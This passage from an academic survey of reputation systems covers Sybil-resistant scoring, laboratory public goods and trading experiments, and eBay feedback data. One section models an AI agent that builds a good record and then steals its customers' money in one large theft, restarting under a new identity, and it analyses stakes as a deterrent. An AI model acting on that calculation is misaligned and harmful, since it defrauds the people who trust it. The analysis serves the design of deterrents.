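If a market cannot keep false accounts out, it could try to calculate scores that they cannot inflate. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) modelled accounts as the nodes of a network and ratings as the links between them. They proved that no symmetric reputation function is proof against Sybil attacks, apart from trivial ones such as giving everybody the same score. A function is symmetric, as Traupman explains, if scores stay the same when the nodes are relabelled, so it uses only the pattern of ratings and gives no account special weight because of who owns it.

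Symmetry makes a reputation function vulnerable to a simple attack. Suppose a badly rated seller can see the whole network. Without needing any real customers, the seller can create a false account for every real one and have the false accounts rate one another exactly as the real accounts do. The two networks are then identical, and the seller owns the false copy of the most trusted account. A function that uses only the pattern of ratings cannot distinguish the networks, so it must give that copy the same score as the original.

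Measuring trust from a chosen starting point can prevent sellers from raising their scores with false accounts. One method uses maximum flow, which treats each rating as a pipe with that capacity and calculates how much trust can flow from the starting point to a given account. Suppose a marketplace trusts an auditor, the auditor gives an honest trader a rating of 10, and that trader gives a seller a rating of 4. The seller's 1,000 false accounts can rate the seller and one another as highly as they like, but any trust that reaches the seller or these accounts must still pass through the pipe of capacity 4, so the seller's score remains 4.

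This limits each account's score but not the number of accounts that can reach it. If the marketplace calculates each score separately, all 1,000 false accounts can each score 4, because each calculation reuses the same pipe. That may be acceptable when a buyer is deciding whether to trust one seller, but it is a serious flaw if each account with a score of 4 can make ten requests a minute. A commons operator would have to divide one allowance among all the accounts behind the pipe.

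Anchored ratings also need someone to choose the anchors, and honest newcomers whom no trusted party has rated start with no reputation. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) describes a trade-off in decentralised reputation systems between generality, independence from trusted parties and resistance to Sybil attacks. It aims to tolerate such attacks, which is easier than preventing them. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2016) similarly offers a protocol that limits the damage each malicious user can do, whatever the size of the community. Because the limit applies to each user, the total damage presumably still grows with the number of identities an attacker can create.

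### When a good record is worth cashing in

An agent with a single, genuine identity may still sacrifice it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that builds a reputation and can at any time use it for one large theft. New standards for agent identity, ratings and payment on the Ethereum blockchain motivated the model, but it applies wherever reputation attracts business and identities are replaceable.

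Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe the agent's record. F is its score, and M is the depth of evidence behind the score, so a perfect rating from three customers has a high F and a low M. Together they determine v, the volume of business customers give the agent. Volume is zero if either number is zero, and raising F increases v by more when M is high. Each period, an honest agent also chooses how much to spend on quality. F gradually rises with good work, and M with more business.

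An agent that cheats takes part of the money it handles and then restarts with a small F and M. The market may require the agent to deposit money as a stake, which it forfeits if it misbehaves.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Volume of business entrusted to the agent | Up to 1 |
| θ | Share of volume that a cheat can take | 0.5 |
| f | Share of volume that an honest agent earns in fees | 0.05 |
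| κS | Stake, as a share of volume | 0 at first |
| a | Cost per period of locking up one unit of stake | 0.02 |
| κR | Fixed cost of restarting after cheating | 0.1 |

An honest agent earns fv in fees and pays aκSv to keep its stake locked up. A cheat takes θv, forfeits κSv and pays κR to restart. Subtracting one from the other, cheating pays more in the current period if

[θ − f − κS(1 − a)]v − κR > 0.

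The condition leaves out what the honest agent spends on quality. An agent that cheats saves that money, so the true gain from cheating is slightly larger than the condition implies.

With no stake, the example gives 0.45v − 0.1. The gain from cheating grows with the agent's volume but the cost of restarting does not, so an agent with a larger reputation has a stronger incentive to cheat.

| Volume, v | Gain from cheating with no stake | Stake that removes the gain |
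|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.01 | None needed |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 26% of volume |
| 1 | 0.35 | 36% of volume |

The break-even volume is about 0.22. Below it, the agent would lose money by cheating even if it cared nothing for its future. Above it, whether the agent stays honest depends on how much its record will earn it later. Customers usually entrust more money to an agent with a long, successful record, but in this calculation the extra money makes cheating worthwhile.

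### The future value of the record

The one-period condition leaves out the main reason to protect a reputation, which is future income. Gatta and colleagues include it by comparing two plans. The agent can cheat now and continue from the restart point, or stay honest now and continue with its record intact. They write β for the value of next period's income relative to this period's. The factor β works much like the continuation probability δ, and is closer to 1 when customers arrive more often.

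In the simplest case, records change extremely slowly, so an honest agent keeps its current volume indefinitely and its fees are worth fv/(1 − β) in total. An agent that restarts stays near the bottom. If its volume after restarting is 0.01, the example gives the following totals for an agent with v = 1 and no stake.

| β | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating and restarting |
|---|---|---|
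| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.41 |

Only the least patient of these agents cheats. Even at β = 0.8, cheating is profitable only above a volume of about 0.39, compared with 0.22 when the agent ignores the future.

Future income can also reverse the relationship between reputation and temptation. An extra unit of volume adds θ to what an agent can take by cheating and f/(1 − β) to the value of staying honest. In the example, where θ is 50% and f is 5%, temptation therefore rises with reputation only if β is below 0.9. At 0.9, the value of staying honest equals ten periods of fees, the same amount as a single theft. A principal that plans to close its agent down next month has a much lower β than one that is building a business, and customers cannot tell from a rating which kind of principal an agent has.

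The slow-moving case overstates the effect of reputation in one respect, because a cheat has no chance to rebuild. Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically, with θ = 0.7, f = 0.06 and κR = 0.05. They measured the share of all combinations of score and depth at which cheating was the agent's best choice. Higher stakes generally reduced that share, as did a higher β. When records changed by only 0.1% per period and β was 0.9, a large enough stake eliminated cheating within the range they tested, which went up to 30% of volume. The simple formulas were accurate at that speed, but less so as the rate of change rose towards 20%. At those faster rates, temptation rose with reputation in some parts of the range and fell in others.

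The numerical results also show that cheating was generally attractive in fewer cases when the cheater had to restart under a new name (whitewashing) than when it could keep its old name with a lower score. If it keeps its name, a theft counts as one very bad rating. If each period's rating has a weight of 10%, an agent that steals from all its current customers keeps 90% of its score, along with the depth of its record. A market that simply averages ratings could therefore deter theft less than one where thieves have to change their names.

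### What stakes cost honest agents

An agent that misbehaves loses its stake even if it plans to leave the market or return under another name, and no trading partner has to give up a profitable deal to punish it. Friedman and Resnick had considered a similar bond but preferred entry fees, because a bond needs a central authority to decide who has misbehaved.

Honest agents pay for this protection in every period. In the example, locking up a stake of 36% of volume costs an agent 0.007 per unit of volume, or about 14% of its fee income. Gatta and colleagues found that stakes can also lower the quality of honest work, because the locking cost makes extra business less profitable and gives the agent less reason to spend money on improving its score. They recommend setting the stake no higher than necessary to prevent cheating. Paying interest on it, or accepting assets that have few other uses,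 would reduce the cost.

For very patient agents, a stake can increase the temptation to cheat. An agent that cheats loses the stake once, whereas an honest agent pays to lock it up in every period, at a total cost of a/(1 − β) per unit of stake. With a = 0.02, that total exceeds the stake itself when β is above 0.98. Raising the stake then makes honesty less attractive relative to cheating for agents with a large volume. Gatta and colleagues showed that this never makes an honest agent cheat in the slow-moving case if the locking cost per unit of stake is lower than the fee per unit of volume. They left open what happens when stakes are so expensive that honest work is no longer profitable.

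The model also assumes that a cheat always forfeits its stake. If it forfeits the stake only with probability p, the term κS(1 − a) in the one-period condition becomes κS(p − a). At v = 1, the stake needed to remove the gain from cheating rises from 36% of volume to 73% when p is one half and 152% when p is one quarter, even if the cheat always pays the cost of restarting.

Overuse of a commons is likely to have a low chance of detection, p, and the harm has little to do with how much customers' money an agent handles. The stake should therefore depend on the agent's use of the shared service. In the ten-agent example, an agent gains 2 from an extra request, so a stake of 2/p is enough to deter it. If p is one in ten, the stake is 20, about the same as the entry cost needed to deter whitewashing. Unlike an entry cost, though, the stake is returned to honest agents when they leave. If locking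 up money costs 2% a round, a stake of 20 costs them 0.4 a round, out of the 6 they earn from trade. If p is one in a hundred, the stake is 200 and costs 4 a round, two-thirds of what they earn. False accusations can also cost honest agents money. An agent with a one in twenty chance per round of losing a stake of 20 by mistake loses another 1 a round on average.

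## Laboratory experiments with people

Experiments in which people play for real money can test whether reputation restrains them and whether they will punish someone who has harmed a group. Most use a public goods game, in which players choose whether to pay into a pot that the experimenter multiplies and shares equally among everyone. Withholding money resembles overusing a commons, because the player gains but the others together lose more. When groups play repeatedly without any remedy, many people pay in at first, but contributions usually fall from round to round.

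### Linking a commons to private dealings

Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck (2002) tested whether people would contribute if their record carried over into a second game. The players were 114 first-year students in 19 groups of six. Each started with DM 20 (about £10) and kept one pseudonym throughout. Semmann gives a full account in *Human Cooperative Behavior* (2003).

In a public goods round, each player could pay DM 2.50 into a pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally among all six players. A contributor got back only DM 0.83 of each DM 2.50, so a player who withheld the payment gained DM 1.67 and cost the other five a total of DM 4.17. In a helping round, each player had one chance to give another player DM 4 at a cost of DM 2.50. Before the donor decided, a screen showed what the recipient had done in both games. The players knew that a recipient would never get a chance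 to repay the same donor.

Ten groups alternated between the two games for 16 rounds. The other nine played eight public goods rounds first and then eight helping rounds. All 19 groups finished with four more public goods rounds, but only about half of them learned in round 17 that there would be no more helping rounds.

| Public goods rounds | Contributions in alternating groups | Contributions in block groups |
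|---|---|---|
| First eight | Stayed high | Fell |
| Rounds 17–20, end of helping not announced | Held up | Held up |
| Rounds 17–20, end of helping announced | Fell | Fell |

Players in the alternating groups more often refused to help anyone who had withheld money in the previous public goods round. In the block groups, players who had often withheld money also tended to get more refusals when the helping rounds began. The alternating groups earned significantly more from their first eight public goods rounds than the block groups.

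The last four rounds provide the best evidence that players were protecting their future income. The groups played the same game and differed only in whether they could still expect helping rounds. Each condition had only four or five groups, but the difference in contributions was large and appeared in both the alternating and the block groups. The announcement cut the formal models' continuation probability for helping to zero, and contributions fell as the models predict.

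This experiment is the closest test of whether private dealings can enforce a reputation earned in a commons. Players who withheld money from the pot harmed the whole group, and individuals could punish them in a separate game without hurting anyone else. Panchanathan and Boyd later modelled the same arrangement. Withholding DM 2.50 left a player DM 1.67 better off but could lose that player a gift of DM 4 in the next helping round. Contributing was therefore worthwhile if withholding lost a player an average of at least 0.42 gifts over the rest of the game.

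However, a donor who refused to help saved DM 2.50, whereas refusing a profitable trade costs money, so the experiment does not show that people would enforce the rule at their own expense. Detection was also certain, and the pot started afresh each round, so players could not do lasting damage to it.

### Enforcement by outsiders

The donors in that experiment belonged to the group that the free rider had harmed, but an overuser's customers often come from outside the group it harms. *Reputation is valuable within and outside one's own social group* (Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski, 2005) also tested donors from outside the group. It placed 228 students in 19 sets of 12 and gave each player some helping partners from their own public goods group and some from the other group. Players again refused help more often to those who had withheld money, and donors from the other group did so about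 as often as donors who had lost money themselves. The paper concludes that people treat cooperation as an honest signal even when they have not benefited from it.

That is encouraging for a market in which most customers never use the commons in question. But the comparison is weakened because 103 of the 228 students said afterwards that they had not been aware whether a helping partner was also in their public goods group. Some of them may have treated insiders and outsiders alike because they did not know which was which.

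People also reward generosity that doesn't benefit their group. In another of Semmann's experiments, 12 groups played a helping game in which each player could also give money to UNICEF in public. One player in each group followed secret instructions, always giving to UNICEF in six groups and never giving in the other six. The instructed givers and non-givers helped other players equally often, but the other players refused to help the non-givers 52% of the time and the givers 30% of the time. Each mark given to charity brought back only 0.33 marks in extra help. The rewards people give for good conduct may therefore be too small to cover its cost, so it matters how much business an overuser stands to lose.

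A public record helps much less when people can't act on it in separate dealings. In *Groups and scores* (Duca and Nax, 2018), 192 people played public goods games in groups of four that were reshuffled every round. In one version, players could see whether each member of their new group had contributed in the previous round. In another, everyone in a group received the same score, based on how many had contributed. In a third, players rated one another but knew only their own payoff and the total number of contributors.

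Contributions declined at a similar rate in every version, as they did without scores. Players gave more when their group had better scores, but not enough to sustain cooperation. Duca and Nax suggest this was because players could not single anyone out. A player who withheld money from a group with one free rider also hurt its other members, and lowered either their own score or the group's. The same happens when one of the ten agents on a booking service retaliates with extra requests. The scores covered only the previous round, so a longer record might have worked better. Still, the contrast with the alternating groups suggests that a record needs to affect some other interaction in which people can refuse a particular person.

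### Simple scores or standing

Refusing to help a free rider damages the refuser's own record if players judge others by a simple score, but not if they judge by standing. *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity* (Milinski, Semmann and colleagues, 2001) tested which rule people follow by planting a player who never helped in each of 23 groups of seven. The other players had good reason to refuse this person, so people who judged by standing would not have thought less of those who did.

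Players penalised those refusals almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing does. People who had refused to help the planted player also helped others more than usual, as if to repair their score. They would not have needed to do so if they had expected others to excuse the refusal. Showing players the records needed to judge whether a refusal was justified made no obvious difference, perhaps because they had all watched every decision.

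Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, suggests that people prefer scores because missing just one refusal in a chain of earlier refusals can make it impossible to work out someone's standing. A score of +15 is still good even if the observer missed a few encounters. Software could easily follow a long chain of refusals, but it would still need a complete record of them.

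Later evidence is mixed. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (2026) lists experiments both for and against the idea that people consider whom someone refused to help. *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* (2025) reports an experiment with good, neutral and bad reputations. Refusing to help a person with a bad reputation left the refuser's own reputation unchanged, while other refusals generally lowered it by one level. This pattern is closer to standing than to image scoring.

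In the same experiment, helping always raised the helper's reputation, even if the recipient's was bad. People do not seem to spontaneously penalise those who deal with a culprit, which is a problem if a market depends on customers boycotting overusers. A platform would probably have to build such a penalty into its scoring.

### Gossip and costly punishment

Players who can fine one another have a more direct way of dealing with free riders. In an online experiment, 265 Americans played four rounds of a public goods game, changing groups each time. Some could send notes about their group members to those members' next groups for free. Others could spend one point to take three points from someone, and still others could do both.

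Contributions averaged 7.4 points out of 10 when players could gossip and 6.4 when they could not, a difference of borderline statistical significance. They averaged 7.2 when players could punish and 6.6 when they could not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effects on earnings were clearer. Players who could gossip earned an average total of 64 points, compared with 56 for those who could not. Players who could punish earned 55, compared with 65 for those who could not, because every fine destroyed four points.

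In a later game without gossip, players who had earlier been able to gossip entrusted more money to strangers and returned a larger share of what they were entrusted with. But the design favoured gossip by making it free, and four rounds gave punishment little time to work. Contributions under punishment seemed to be pulling ahead in the last two rounds. The experimenters also had to fill in for participants who dropped out, which may have added noise.

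Gossip and fines can also work together. Milinski describes an experiment in which players could both fine one another and refuse help to people with bad records. They imposed far fewer fines than players who had no reputations to rely on, and concentrated them on free riders, whom they fined severely. Given the choice, people preferred having both fines and reputations. A marketplace might similarly rely on lost business to deal with most overuse and reserve fines for the worst offenders.

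### Trade with and without feedback

*How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2004) studied sellers who take a buyer's money and ship nothing, the kind of misconduct that marketplace ratings are designed to record. In each of 30 rounds, a buyer and a seller started with 35 cents each, and the buyer could keep the money or send it to the seller to order an item. If the seller shipped the item, each ended the round with 50 cents. If the seller didn't, the seller had 70 cents and the buyer had none. A buyer who cares only about money should therefore order only if the chance of shipment is above 70%.

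Each of the 144 students traded in one of three markets. In the strangers market, buyers knew nothing about a seller's past and never met the same seller twice. The feedback market matched people in the same way but showed buyers the seller's full shipping record. In the partners market, each person traded with the same partner throughout. The shipping rates below come from a companion article, *Trust among Internet Traders* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2004). Multiplying them by the buying rates gives the share of possible trades that succeeded.

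| Market | Buyers who ordered | Orders shipped | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 37% | 39% | 14% |
| Strangers with feedback | 56% | 73% | 41% |
| Fixed partners | 83% | 87% | 72% |

The market with feedback was 2.8 times as efficient as the one without it, and the market with fixed partners was 1.8 times as efficient as the one with feedback. Standard theory predicts no difference between the feedback and fixed-partner markets, because sellers should care only that future buyers will know their record, whoever those buyers are. Trade collapsed in both markets in the last two rounds, when a good record was about to become worthless.

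Bolton and colleagues attribute the gap to benefits that traders in the feedback market create for others. A buyer who orders from a seller with no record produces information that later buyers can use. Buyers earned an average of 31 cents on these orders, compared with 35 cents for not ordering and 40 cents for ordering from a seller who had shipped last time. A buyer would therefore do better to let others test the newcomers, but buyers still ordered from them 77% of the time.

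Sellers who cheated also drove customers away from honest sellers. When a seller had shipped its last order, buyers ordered from it about 67% of the time if their own last purchase had gone well, but only about 58% of the time if their last seller had cheated them. Buyers' trust in the market was a commons, and even perfectly accurate ratings of individual sellers did not fully protect it. Bolton and colleagues suggest also publishing the shipping rate for the whole market, so that buyers give less weight to their own bad luck.

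Bolton, Loebecke and Ockenfels found in *Does Competition Promote Trust and Trustworthiness in Online Trading?* that competition improved trust and efficiency in markets with feedback where buyers and sellers were strangers. Buyers usually avoided sellers with bad reputations, even when those sellers offered a substantial discount. But these buyers were protecting their own money. The customers of an agent that overloads a booking site don't have that motive, so the result does not show that they would turn down the agent's discounts.

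### Fixed names and accurate records

Another of Semmann's experiments gave 120 students two pseudonyms each. Donors in the helping game could see what a player had done under one name but not under the other. In half of the groups, players contributed 63% of the time under the name that carried a reputation and 44% under the other. In the remaining groups, which used the names in the opposite order, the figures were 66% and 48%. Players therefore contributed less when donors could not see what they did, but they did not stop. Semmann suspects that playing the helping game raised contributions under both names.

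The experimenters decided which name a player used in each round, so nobody could drop a damaged name and start again. Sellers in the trading experiment couldn't do this either, so a seller without a record really was new. Bolton and colleagues expect newcomers on real platforms to be less trustworthy, because some will be cheats who have changed their names. If so, a buyer's average return from trying a newcomer would fall further below the 35 cents the buyer can keep by not trading.

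The records in the helping games and the trading experiment were also accurate. A computer logged every decision, so players could not invent ratings, buy them or forget to leave them. The stakes were small and hardly varied. A seller in the trading experiment could gain only 20 cents by cheating, however good their record. Sellers therefore could not build a reputation on small orders and then steal a large one, the temptation Gatta and colleagues modelled.

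## Field data from online marketplaces

Field data show what a good reputation is worth to its owner. They also show how much a record can differ from what happened, because eBay's record contains only what buyers and sellers choose to write about each other, whereas a computer in a laboratory market records every shipment.

### How eBay's feedback works

*Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions* (Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2002) described eBay's feedback system as it stood in 1999. After a sale, the buyer and seller could each rate the other +1, 0 or −1 and add a line of text. A user's score was the number of people who had rated that user positively minus the number who had rated them negatively. Buyers saw the seller's score on each item's page, but to find complaints they had to click on the score and scroll through all the comments.

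Most buyers had no other way to learn about a seller. In a sample of 1,000 sellers who made 168,680 sales over five months, 89% of buyer–seller pairs traded only once.

Resnick and Zeckhauser also examined 36,233 sales of items listed on one day in February 1999. Buyers rated the seller in 51.7% of these sales. Of their ratings, 99.1% were positive, 0.6% were negative and 0.3% were neutral.

Even so, a seller's record helped to predict complaints. If P is the number of positive ratings a seller already has and N the number of neutral and negative ones, the estimated odds that the next sale would bring a neutral or negative rating were

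ln(odds) = −3.94 − 0.51 ln(P + 1) + 0.77 ln(N + 1).

| Seller's record | eBay's score | Estimated chance of a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| No ratings | 0 | 1.91% |
| 100 positive | 100 | 0.18% |
| 100 positive, 3 negative | 97 | 0.53% |

The last two sellers have almost the same score, but one is about three times as likely to cause a complaint. A buyer who used the formula to skip the riskier half of all listings would have avoided more than four-fifths of the sales that ended in a complaint. But the formula can predict only the problems that buyers reported.

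### What a good record is worth

Established sellers may get higher prices because of their ratings, or because they have learned to write better descriptions and answer questions faster. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, separated these explanations by having one dealer sell under several names. John Swanson, a co-author who dealt in vintage postcards and had a score above 2,000, prepared 200 pairs of similar lots. He sold one randomly chosen lot from each pair under his established name and the other under one of seven new names. He provided the same service under every name and listed the lots in each pair two weeks apart.

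The established name sold 63% of its lots and the new names sold 56%. Taking unsold lots into account, Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established name, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1% to 19%. Some of the premium may have come from repeat customers. Counting each bidder once per lot, people who had rated Swanson before the experiment made up 24% of the bidders on the established name's lots and 11% of those on the new names' lots.

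On a $15 lot, a premium of 8.1% is worth about $1.20. A seller who takes the buyer's money and keeps the postcards gains up to $15, so it would take more than 12 later sales of the same size for the lost premiums to exceed that gain. The threat of losing the premium therefore strongly deters a dealer who lists dozens of items a week, but only weakly deters someone clearing out an attic.

Bad ratings had no measurable effect in a second, smaller experiment. The researchers bought lots from three of the new names and left one or two complaints about each. In 35 further pairs, the names with complaints sold 14 lots and the names without them sold 16. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, but buyers seem to have missed a useful warning. Among sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings in the 1999 data, 2.5% of sales led to a complaint when the seller had exactly one earlier complaint,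 compared with 0.7% when the seller had none. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the overall score, which a single complaint barely changes.

*The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) followed eBay sellers over time and found a much larger effect. Sellers' sales went from growing by 5% a week to shrinking by 8% a week after their first negative rating. If those rates lasted ten weeks, a seller who started with 100 sales a week would be making 163 a week without the negative rating and 43 with it. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and hurt sales much less.

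Part of this decline may have a different cause. Sellers who are losing interest in their business may list fewer items and serve customers badly, so sales fall and complaints rise together. Cabral and Hortacsu found that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and that sellers received more negative ratings than usual just before they left. Some may have left because buyers avoided them, while others may have stopped protecting their reputation because they already planned to leave.

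How a site displays ratings also matters. In an earlier version of their study, Cabral and Hortacsu found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003.

### Retaliation and silence

Until 2007, eBay published each rating immediately, so a seller could respond to a complaint by rating the buyer negatively. For *Engineering Trust* (2012), Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels studied about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007 while advising eBay on its feedback system. When both sides gave a negative rating, the seller rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who gave a negative rating typically did so within a day if the buyer's rating had been negative, but took about three days if it had been positive.

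The correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 when the seller went second and 0.35 when the buyer did. This gap suggests retaliation, because if both sides were simply annoyed by something like a parcel lost in the post, the order of the ratings should make little difference.

Sellers also tended to return ratings. They rated 87% of the buyers who had already rated them, compared with 51% of those who had not. This reciprocity leads traders to report satisfactory sales, but the threat of retaliation deters them from reporting bad ones.

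*Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) cites Nosko and Tadelis's finding that buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one. Fear of retaliation is probably one reason. Dellarocas and Wood used the pattern of missing ratings to estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of eBay transactions. In a sample from eBay's American site, buyers gave a neutral, negative or later withdrawn rating in only about 1% of sales.

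Together, these figures suggest that about one disappointment in twenty was recorded. The comparison is rough because the data come from different years and mild dissatisfaction is not misconduct. But it suggests that the chance of detection, p in the formal models, can be low even when the victim knows what happened and who did it.

One remedy is to hide each rating until both sides have submitted theirs or the deadline has passed. RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for jobs, switched to hidden ratings in 2005. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but programmers also received fewer ratings. On MercadoLivre, eBay's Brazilian site, which also hid ratings, 18.7% of buyers' ratings were neutral, negative or later withdrawn, compared with 1.4% on eBay's American site. Differences in postal services or trading habits could explain some of that gap.

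eBay chose another solution in 2007. It kept the old ratings but also let buyers score sellers from 1 to 5 on the accuracy of the description, communication, shipping time and shipping charges. Sellers saw only their averages, and only after at least ten ratings, so they could not tell who had marked them down. When Bolton and colleagues tested a similar design in the laboratory, it raised the efficiency of trade by 27%. Hidden ratings raised it by 16%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

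On eBay, buyers who left an ordinary rating also added the new anonymous scores about 70% of the time, so they were evidently willing to use them. The ordinary ratings hardly changed in the first ten weeks. These early figures do not show whether the new scores led sellers to treat buyers better.

### Inflated and planted ratings

When nearly everyone has an excellent score, ratings do little to distinguish good sellers from mediocre ones. Among 742,829 eBay users with at least one rating, Bolton and colleagues found that 67% had a perfect record and 80.5% had more than 99% positive ratings.

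Airbnb has the same problem. Hu and colleagues, citing research by Zervas, Filippas and others, report that nearly all Airbnb listings score between 4.5 and 5 stars. They attribute much of the rise in online ratings to laxer standards rather than better service. If standards slip, a score of 4.8 can indicate worse service than it did a few years earlier.

Rating inflation may reinforce itself when platforms punish low scores. Uber may remove drivers whose average rating falls below a threshold, so a passenger who gives an adequate driver three stars could contribute to that driver's removal. Once most passengers give five stars to avoid this, a four-star rating becomes a criticism.

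Sellers can also arrange false ratings. The postcard experiment shows how easy this is, because the researchers bought from their own seller accounts and posted complaints that looked like any other buyer's. A dishonest seller could post praise the same way, or pay others to do it.

At first, any eBay user could rate any other. From February 1999, eBay accepted negative ratings only from parties to a sale, and a year later it extended the rule to all ratings. The score also counts each rater only once, so a seller needs a rating from a different account for each extra point.

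These rules make false praise more expensive but do not prevent it. If each sham sale costs 50 cents in fees and effort, 100 positive ratings cost $50. Those ratings would make a new seller look about ten times safer under the 1999 formula. A few false ratings would probably help little, since the new seller names in the postcard experiment did not get measurably better prices after earning their first positive ratings.

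### Paying for honest feedback

Honest ratings are a public good, and the eBay data give a rough idea of what one is worth to later buyers. One complaint about a fairly new seller raises the estimated risk of a problem from 0.7% to 2.5%. If a problem costs a buyer the full price of a $15 item, avoiding that seller saves each later buyer about 27 cents on average, or $13.50 in total for fifty buyers. The buyer who wrote the complaint gets none of these savings, spends a minute writing it and may face retaliation.

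Resnick and Zeckhauser suggest that courtesy or a sense of civic duty leads so many buyers to leave ratings anyway. Courtesy would also explain why they complain so rarely. Some buyers hope for a good rating in return, and ratings seem to be less common where buyers can't receive one. On Amazon's German site, where only ratings left by buyers were public, sellers reported receiving one in about 41% of transactions, compared with about 70% on eBay.

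A platform that pays buyers a flat fee for ratings rewards careless answers as much as honest ones. Paying only for ratings that match the next buyer's doesn't solve this, because if most buyers are satisfied, a buyer who had a bad experience is still more likely to be paid for reporting a good one.

In 2005 Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a scheme that avoids this problem. It treats each rating as a forecast of what another buyer will report, and pays according to the forecast's accuracy. Suppose that a buyer who has had a good experience should expect the next buyer to have one with probability 0.9, and that after a bad experience the probability is 0.6. The platform turns a "good" report into a forecast f of 0.9 and a "bad" report into a forecast of 0.6. It then pays

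1 − (x − f)² dollars,

where x is 1 if the next buyer reports a good experience and 0 if not. If the next buyer is honest, the expected payments are as follows.

| Buyer's experience | Payment for an honest report | Payment for a false report |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $0.91 | $0.82 |
| Bad | $0.76 | $0.67 |

Honesty earns 9 cents more in both cases. The original proposal did not consider the risk of retaliation. If 9 cents is too little to make up for that risk, the platform can multiply all the payments.

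Honest reporting is a stable outcome of the scheme, but so is universal praise, which pays buyers more. If every buyer always reports a good experience, each earns 99 cents, and any buyer who reports a bad one earns less. The scheme also needs another buyer who can judge the same seller. Someone who sees an agent overload a shared service can expect confirmation only if others noticed the slowdown and can tell who caused it.

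More ratings are useful only if they improve trade. Fradkin and Holtz tested incentives to review in a field experiment on Airbnb. Platform Papers' summary of their research, *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, recommends judging reputation systems by transaction volume and the quality of matches between buyers and sellers.

### Ratings and platform guarantees

Buyers on a modern marketplace may also rely on refunds, payment checks and the platform's power to suspend sellers. In 1999 eBay offered few of these protections. It did not vouch for its sellers, and it checked only that buyers had a working email address. Few people used the escrow option, in which a third party holds the payment until the buyer accepts the goods. eBay later asked for a credit card from people who registered with some free email addresses, which made it harder to return under a new name.

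Ratings help a buyer avoid a bad seller, while a refund limits the loss if the buyer chooses one anyway. By the 1999 estimates, a new seller had a 1.91% chance of causing a complaint, so a buyer's expected loss was about 1.9 cents per dollar if every complaint meant losing the full price. A guarantee that refunded 90% of the price would cut this to 0.19 cents and leave the buyer with less reason to check the seller's record. The platform would then need its own way to recover money from dishonest sellers or remove them, and both work better when it knows who they are.

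Studies of collectibles suggest that independent checks can partly replace ratings. Jin and Kato found that negative ratings made sports cards less likely to sell unless a professional had graded the card. Dewally and Ederington found that a seller's reputation mattered more for comic books without a professional grade. But grading covers only the item's quality, so buyers still have to trust the seller to send it.

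The eBay studies do not show how much of the market's success is due to ratings. Swanson's established and new seller names operated under the same platform rules, so the 8.1% premium measures the value of a better record within that system. The premium also looks too large to reflect reported risk alone. If a new seller has a 1.91% chance of failing to deliver anything of value, even a perfectly safe seller should earn a premium of only about 2%. Buyers may have feared problems that never appeared in the record, or preferred a dealer they knew.

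None of these studies varied refunds or suspensions while leaving the ratings unchanged, so they do not measure how much either contributed. The nearest comparison is the laboratory market run by Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, where feedback greatly increased trade without any refunds or suspensions. Ratings alone can therefore support some trade, but eBay's 99.1% positive ratings are not evidence that ratings kept almost every seller honest, because eBay also pursued fraud and many unhappy buyers left no feedback.

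### Harm that ratings leave out

Even if every buyer left an honest rating, the record would cover only how sellers treated buyers. Resnick and Zeckhauser sorted the 173 neutral and negative comments in their sample by type of complaint, placing some in more than one category.

| Buyer's complaint | Comments |
|---|---|
| Item damaged, not as described or a replica | 41 |
| Item never arrived after payment | 40 |
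| Other communication problems | 35 |
| Seller backed out of the sale | 31 |
| Slow shipping | 19 |

None of these categories covers harm to anyone outside the sale, and neither do the four questions eBay added in 2007. Suppose a ticket reseller uses software to buy most of the seats for a concert within seconds. If it describes the tickets accurately and delivers them promptly at a fair shipping charge, it can earn top marks on all four. The fans who found the concert sold out bought nothing from the reseller, so they cannot rate it.

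In eBay's earliest years, those fans could have left a comment, because any user could rate any other. eBay later restricted ratings to the buyer and seller in a sale, which made false ratings more expensive but also shut out third parties. To collect reports of overuse, a market would have to accept them from people who have no purchase to back up their claims. It would then need other evidence, such as a log of who used the shared service and when.

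## Case studies of the institutions that support reputation and shared resources

Ratings like eBay's come from trading partners, so they miss the harm when someone takes too much from a village's shared pasture or canal. The neighbours who lose grass or water have bought nothing from that person. Some villages have managed this problem for centuries. Medieval merchants had a related problem, because a stranger who cheated them could leave town before any court acted.

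### Pastures and canals that lasted

Hardin argued that herdsmen who share an open pasture will inevitably ruin it. Ostrom (1990) responded with field evidence in *Governing the Commons*. Her colleagues had compiled a bibliography of nearly 5,000 case studies by anthropologists, historians, foresters and others, who rarely cited work outside their own disciplines. She compared 14 cases in detail, some of which covered several neighbouring villages or canals. In the oldest case, users had probably run their own commons for close to 1,000 years.

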